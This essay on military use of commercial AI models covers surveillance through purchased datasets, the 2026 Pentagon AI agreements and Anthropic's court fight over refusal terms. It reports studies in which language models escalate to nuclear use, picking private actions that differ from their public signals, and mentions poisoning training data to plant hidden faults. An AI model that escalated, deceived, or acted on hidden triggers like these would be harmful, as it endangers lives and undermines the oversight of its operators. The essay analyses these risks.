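Combining datasets makes them much more revealing. Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones, without names. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, so property records can supply a name. Comparing the location records with the times and places of protests produces a list of protesters. No one sold the agency that list, and a lawyer who approved each purchase separately might never have considered it.

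The labour required used to limit this kind of work even where the law did not. If an analyst needs an hour to build a file on one person, 100,000 files would take about 50 analysts a year. A model that took a minute per file could finish in about 70 days, and ten copies of it could finish in a week.

This is the gap Amodei had in mind when he objected to "all lawful use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* summarises his warning that current laws leave room for mass surveillance through commercial datasets. If buying and combining the data is lawful, an "any lawful use" clause permits the military to use a model for it. OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Amodei's warning and OpenAI's account could both be true if officials don't count analysing purchased data as surveillance.

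OpenAI's first published text of the contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but left open whether information on general sale is private. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reported that the company announced an amendment on 2 March 2026, after criticism from its employees and from users who switched to Claude. The new text bans intentional domestic surveillance and records the Pentagon's understanding that this includes deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Having that understanding in writing helps because the government does most of the interpreting under this contract.

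The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a loophole. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign agent's contacts in a purchased dataset, and the answer includes files on 3,000 Americans. The Pentagon could say it was looking for the agent and found the Americans by accident. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or setting procedures for handling them.

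Anthropic's ban would not depend on intention, but the two sides could argue over how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". Google's reported clause leaves unclear whether the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the clause does not even discourage mass surveillance that a supervisor has approved.

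### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies. In alphabetical order, they are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Early reports, including one by the German broadcaster DW, left out Oracle.

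The release describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other contract terms. The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Google's terms appear to differ, because Google reportedly agreed to adjust its settings on request, while OpenAI says it controls its own safety software.

The companies also sell different things, which affects how they could enforce their terms. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing infrastructure, while Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A cloud host might be able to suspend an account over a forbidden use, but if Nvidia objected to one, the Pentagon would still have the model weights.

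In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic, and whether the agreements allow incidental surveillance of Americans. She set a deadline of 20 July.

The new deals also made the Pentagon less dependent on any one supplier. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

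Disclosures since then have revealed little more. The government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, and by September it had not released the other companies' equivalents.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's October contract templates against ideological bias put duties on the supplier. None of the duties it describes limits what the armed forces may do with a model. The Pentagon can enforce the supplier's duties far more easily than a developer can enforce a usage policy, because the Pentagon has the model and can test it.

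### Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit

Microsoft has acted on its terms against a military customer. Its standard terms, which apply to Israel's defence ministry, prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees protested about the company's work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms.

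Less than three months later, on 6 August, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had withdrawn services.

The breach came to light because people talked to journalists. Smith acknowledged in his message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that The Guardian had sources outside the company with information Microsoft could not access. The files were on Microsoft's own computers, but the company had promised customers not to look at their content. An armed force has good reason to insist on such a promise, and a supplier that makes it has to rely on other evidence of a breach.

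Microsoft's own business records supported parts of the reporting. Without opening any of the ministry's files, reviewers went through financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. A supplier could check such records routinely and ask questions when one customer's storage suddenly rises, though a rise does not prove surveillance.

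The company could also respond to a breach without dropping the customer. It withdrew particular subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft finished its review in 2026 and presented the outcome in *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that even then nobody had examined the stored data, so the review could not establish what the unit had kept or how it had used it. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it makes deals with security agencies and an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. Part of the problem may have been inside the company. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing.

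Microsoft's withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Amazon would find it harder to withdraw, because the Project Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from suspending service.

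## What happened when a developer refused the military's terms?

Microsoft enforced terms that its Israeli customer had already accepted, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the Pentagon asked for new terms. Much of what followed is on public record because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted private emails, social media posts and the Pentagon's risk assessment in its ruling of 27 August 2026.

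### The talks

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

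From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael discussed these two bans by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that a surveillance task might collect more about Americans than the user had intended. In an email on 15 January, he said the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI.

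The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of these things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the two bans would have barely limited the Pentagon in practice. Officials objected to a supplier setting them, and Anthropic did not want to rely on officials' own reading of the law.

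Both sides also argued in public. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Amodei and Michael both worried in their emails about the "noise" in the press. This publicity later became central to the lawsuit in California.

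### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and described the meeting in a court statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about Claude being unsafe or vulnerable to compromise. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency.

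Hegseth also mentioned the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The law, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other work. In 2020, for example, President Trump invoked it to get ventilators from General Motors.

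Using the Act on Claude would have raised harder questions than using it on General Motors, which had to make more of a physical product. Anthropic would have had to give up contract terms and perhaps train a different model. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. No court had to decide, because the government did not carry out its threat.

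The two threats were hard to reconcile. Using the Act would have made the Pentagon more dependent on Anthropic, while the other threat rested on the claim that the company was too dangerous to buy from. An official who truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude would hardly want to force the company to keep supplying it, although a military could sensibly want to secure a model for now and replace its supplier later.

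Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

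In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Amazon, which hosts Claude and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

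The government later conceded that no statute allowed this boycott. Its lawyers asked the judge to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order it. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the order when the court ruled in August.

### Two designations

The paperwork came after the announcement. On Monday 2 March Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page risk assessment. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That morning Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

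Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the differences between them later decided the court cases. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code protects the military's most sensitive computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act applies to federal agencies generally, and its main provision is section 4713 of Title 41.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
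| **Passed** | 2010 | 2018 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What the risk is** | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
| **Main safeguards** | Written finding that milder measures would not do; explanation to Congress | Joint recommendation by two senior officials; notice, which can wait in an urgent case |
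| **Who hears a challenge** | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| **Result for Anthropic** | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

Neither statute supported everything in the two posts. Just Security, a legal journal, described section 3252 as a tailored power to protect the most sensitive military systems and warned that Hegseth's statements went well beyond it. The section does not let him ban a supplier from civilian agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

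Hegseth declared under the 2018 Act that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, according to National Law Review. Anthropic received his formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to its opening brief to the appeals court (Anthropic (2026)). The company pointed out that the Pentagon was banning its contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

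### The "approval role" and the executive's question

Michael wrote in his risk assessment that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic for an exception to one of the bans. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions on operations beyond those in its usage policy.

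These accounts overlap. If an armed force needs a supplier's permission to do something the contract forbids, the supplier has a say in that operation, and a commander has good reason to dislike this. But Michael's phrase makes it sound as if Anthropic wanted to approve operations generally, although an operation outside the two banned uses would not have required a call.

The other dispute was about the Anthropic executive's remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic put press articles into the record that identified the operation in question as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael complained that the company had questioned a use its terms clearly permitted. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use.

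The California judge treated the remark as a question that led to nothing, but the appeals court gave it more weight. According to a passage of its opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, the remark alarmed the Pentagon and its contractor, who wondered whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Much of that wording also appears in Michael's assessment. The alarm may well have been real, but by the time of the opinion the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model.

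### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. A company that claims retaliation must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove it would have done the same without that motive.

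The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern, even when they come up in contract talks. She also noted that no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern in the two years Anthropic's restrictions had been in place. Hegseth first raised the designation after the talks had become public, and the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

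The government also hurt its own case by stating in a filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have removed the danger, and the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too "opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate (Fortune (2026)). That is a serious worry, but it applies to every supplier.

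Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires. A damaged reputation supports such a claim only if the government also took away something the person had a legal right to. Lin cited a 1971 case about a law under which officials publicly named excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work, with no chance to respond beforehand. Lin thought that chance would have mattered because the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access to Claude.

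The designation also fell outside section 3252. Lin read the section as covering covert acts by an enemy, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She wrote that if a supplier became an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly, the statute would hardly limit the defense secretary.

Hegseth had also skipped safeguards. He declared that no milder measure would work, but neither the government's record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees contained any discussion of one. The Pentagon's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

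Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, and pointed out that they had changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future versions. The government had also kept working with Anthropic. In April White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, the company's new model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

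Anthropic lost its claim that the President had no power, under any statute or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin held that the company had not proved this. It had cited some procurement laws only in passing, and a breach of those laws would not by itself violate the Constitution. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliation and because they had given Anthropic no fair hearing. A president who told agencies to drop a supplier for some other reason might therefore succeed.

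Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company by lawful means and choose another supplier. Thayer thinks the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with much of that uncertainty by replacing Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

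The challenge under the 2018 Act went directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the Act provides (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). On 8 April three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

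The judges disagreed at the hearing on 19 May. Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, however, criticised Hegseth's decision.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the Act covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

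The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, since the Act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas held that a person can manipulate a product with good intentions. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", RedState reports, but thought its motive did not matter under the Act. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and that training changes how the product works. The company openly said that it altered Claude's function, so the Pentagon did not have to guess whether it would.

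Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software that will not plot routes through nature reserves, and says so in the manual. Section 3252 as Lin read it would not apply, because the company has sabotaged nothing. But the company has deliberately limited what the product can do, so on Katsas's reading the Pentagon could treat the limit as a supply chain risk if it thought troops might need those routes. It would still have to find the risk significant and exclusion necessary, though judges tend to defer to officials on such questions.

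The majority also relied on Claude's refusals of some tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm adds that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The California court had given more weight to the Pentagon's power to test and reject new versions.

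Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", because the majority had concluded that Anthropic met the definition, and she had attacked the designation at the hearing.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Every large developer trains its models to decline some requests. On the majority's reading, an agency can cite that training to exclude one of them, so the outcome would depend heavily on which developer the agency distrusts.

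### How both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different statutes. Section 3252 requires "an adversary", which implies hostility, while the 2018 Act covers "any person". The D.C. Circuit drew this distinction, and a company can easily fall under the 2018 Act without falling under Section 3252.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments about a designation that Hegseth signed the same week, supported by Michael's memorandum. Neither court has to follow the other, and they judged different measures. The California case included a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor, and Lin thought their breadth was strong evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain,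 which is easier to defend as a precaution.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. The agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out the President's order. Asianet Newsable's report that the California decision keeps the ban lifted for now is true only of the measures Lin struck down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

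### Further appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Appeals courts grant few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases chosen for their outcome are weak evidence for a forecast, though the split vote and the breadth of the majority's reading may help Anthropic. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse wrote.

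The government had also appealed the temporary March order in California. Both sides asked the appeals court there to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. To overturn the August judgment, the government would have to file a separate appeal. If the two appeals courts then disagreed about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the issue.

### What refusing can cost a developer

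A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms should expect to lose its contract, and no court has suggested otherwise. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may also lose the work it does for the Pentagon through other companies. An integrator that has built the developer's model into its product would have to remove it, and might not want the developer's next model either. For a developer that reaches the military mainly through integrators, this could cost more than losing its own contract.

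It is less clear whether a quieter refusal would have harmed Anthropic less. Michael wrote that a negotiation that might have been manageable became an unacceptable threat partly because of the company's statements to the press, which suggests that discretion would have helped. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about training would apply equally to a company that had said nothing publicly. Anthropic's statements also gave it the free speech claim it won in California. A developer that refuses in private may cause less anger, but would find it much harder to prove retaliation for speech.

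The D.C. Circuit's reading also gives developers a reason to put their limits in contracts rather than in the model. A contractual ban does not change how the software works, so it is harder to describe as manipulating a product. But leaving limits out of the model would weaken oversight, because a trained refusal is the only safeguard that still works on a network the developer cannot enter.

A small developer with one large customer might have given in or gone bankrupt before any judge ruled. Anthropic waited 27 days after the two posts for the first court order in its favour, while worried customers reconsidered their contracts, but it could pay for two lawsuits at once. Those who filed briefs for it in Washington included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute, according to the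 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of filings. The only outside brief listed for the government came from Thayer.

Anthropic's executives had feared ruin, but by September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. This is poor evidence that a developer can safely refuse. The District Court gave little weight to Anthropic's growth that spring because the court's order had already suspended the measures.

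The circumstances of this dispute were unusual, so other refusals may not lead to the same result. The Pentagon was at war and relied on Claude, senior officials disliked the company's politics, and both sides argued in the press. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that officials will still work with a company they have called a danger if its model is good enough, but few developers have a model that agencies want that badly.

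The court record does not show whether the refusal prevented any harm. The government cited no operation that either of the two remaining bans had stopped, and Anthropic cited no plan to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later signed agreements with other suppliers, so whether it can use AI in those ways now depends on those suppliers' terms, the law and its own officials.

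## Can a model built and tested for civilian use be relied on in war?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable for them. The same doubt applies to less drastic uses, because developers test their models mostly on civilian uses, and a safety test provides evidence only about the conditions it covers.

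### What changes with a new operator

Suppose a developer tests a model on thousands of office questions and finds few serious mistakes. An armed force then gives the model intercepted radio traffic, blurred infrared images and hurried reports full of military slang, none of which appeared in the test. It may also connect the model to a targeting database, so that a wrong answer goes straight into the next step of an attack plan and could kill someone, whereas a civilian user would have lost ten minutes.

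Software can give much worse results in war than in testing even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an image-recognition program flags 99% of military lorries and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 990 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so 99% of its flags are right. In a city with 100 military lorries and 10,000 civilian ones, it flags 99 military lorries and 100 civilian ones, so about half of its flags are wrong.

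An enemy will look for the hard cases that ordinary tests turn up only by chance. If soldiers learn that a certain pattern of netting makes the model mistake a rocket launcher for a farm lorry, they will put it on every launcher. A fault that affected one test image in 1,000 could then affect most of the images that matter. An enemy could also plant false reports among the model's sources, or tamper with the public data that developers use for training. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that such tampering could leave a commercial model with faults that appear only in particular circumstances.

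Even when no enemy is interfering, a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Developers have since released better models, but such a wide range is a reason to test models on each military task separately.

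### A 1% error rate in an office and in a war

Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong answer 1% of the time. An office worker who asks it 100 questions should expect one wrong answer, and has a 37% chance of getting none. A headquarters that uses it for 10,000 target assessments should expect about 100 wrong ones, some of which might lead to missile strikes on empty buildings or clinics.

US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Kane and Chaudhry. At that pace, a headquarters would reach 10,000 assessments in ten days. The real error rate is not public and could be higher or lower than 1%, and people who check the targets may catch some of the mistakes.

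A model may also repeat the same mistake in many places, because all its copies share the same weaknesses, whereas human analysts tend to misread different things. If the model mistakes a certain kind of water tower for a radar mast, it may do so in every town.

Small tests cannot establish that a model is reliable enough for use in war. A model with a true error rate of 3% still has about a 5% chance of answering 100 test questions without a mistake. For testers to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the model must answer about 3,000 questions in a row without a mistake. The testers must know the right answer to each question, and the questions must resemble the conditions of the war in which the model will be used.

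### How the Pentagon tests a model before use

Anthropic's lawsuit in California revealed that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude on simulations of real tasks, but the scores are not public.

Weapons go through a separate testing system. Each armed service has its own testers, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Above them, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sets policy and oversees the testing of major programmes, as NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* explains. Congress created the office in 1983 because it feared that the services were fielding weapons after inadequate tests. The office might never review a chatbot that the Pentagon rents as a cloud service, but it could review a targeting system that contains a language model.

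Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise and shrink on 27 May 2025. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Coverage was thinnest among the fastest-moving programmes. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

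Khlaaf had criticised the cut in 2025, soon after the Pentagon announced its July awards to four AI developers. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was signalling faster adoption "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". She argued that proper testing takes much longer than the department had spent on it before making the awards, and that the four companies' models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. She also said the Pentagon needed independent evidence for the companies' claims.

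The Pentagon did not answer her directly. It told DefenseScoop in a statement that it would assess the models' opportunities and risks while it built prototypes with them, and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". That is a reasonable plan for a prototype, since nobody can test a military use before choosing it. But the official would not say what checks the department had made before the awards. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, saw no harm in experiments but wanted much more evidence, including from the government's own tests, before operational use.

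In an October 2026 review, GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Finding risks is a good sign, because testing is supposed to find them. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage. By February, the office that promotes the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

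Outsiders can also see less than before. On 30 July 2026 the operational test office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, which had often described weapons' faults. According to the Ukrainian news site For-UA, relaying Bloomberg, the official reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. AI does make that easier, but the restriction also takes the reports away from journalists and researchers who used them to check the Pentagon's claims.

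This testing has to fit a tighter schedule because Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release. If five developers each release a model every three months, a new one arrives about every 18 days. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the old practice of testing a system once and then using it for years cannot work for models that change constantly. An installed copy of Claude does not change, but the Pentagon keeps receiving new versions, and its staff keep finding new uses for them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry say it neither named an office to check this nor funded the work.

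### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers outside the Pentagon cannot watch a model advise a commander, so some put models in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

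At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but the game's built-in accidents caused two of these. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, so a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called it cautious.

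The study's design probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". No humans played the same games, so the study does not show that people would have done better.

A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put each version to every model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model picked one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. No model chose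 nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from the researchers counting different things. Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games of that length would include it. The rest may come from playing against an opponent that was also escalating.

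The more useful result for the military from Jensen and colleagues is that models often answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two staff officers who put the same question to the same model could therefore bring their commander opposite advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

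Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as the crisis itself. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs in each condition. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised the figure from 40% to 93%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. The instructions told the models to win and made a launch the surest way to do so, so these rates don't predict how models would behave in a real crisis. But they show that test results from one language and one set of instructions may not hold for another.

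Framing can also make a model less likely to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, while a prompt that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. An armed force that writes its own prompts therefore influences how aggressive the model's advice is, perhaps without realising it.

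Rivera and colleagues reported escalation in such simulations in 2024 for five models that are now obsolete, and a 2025 study found similar results for 12 newer ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### What a simulation can show about real advice

A simulation can show that a model is capable of recommending an action and which conditions make that more likely, but not how often a commander would receive such advice, let alone follow it. A real staff would be more likely to ask for three options with the risks of each than for one choice from a list. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option on the list, the models did so in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

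Researchers also test the public versions of models, while armed forces may use adapted ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested models on planning and targeting, warns that its results do not predict the behaviour of versions trained for military use. Claude Gov might be more or less cautious than the public Claude in a crisis, and only someone with access to it could find out.

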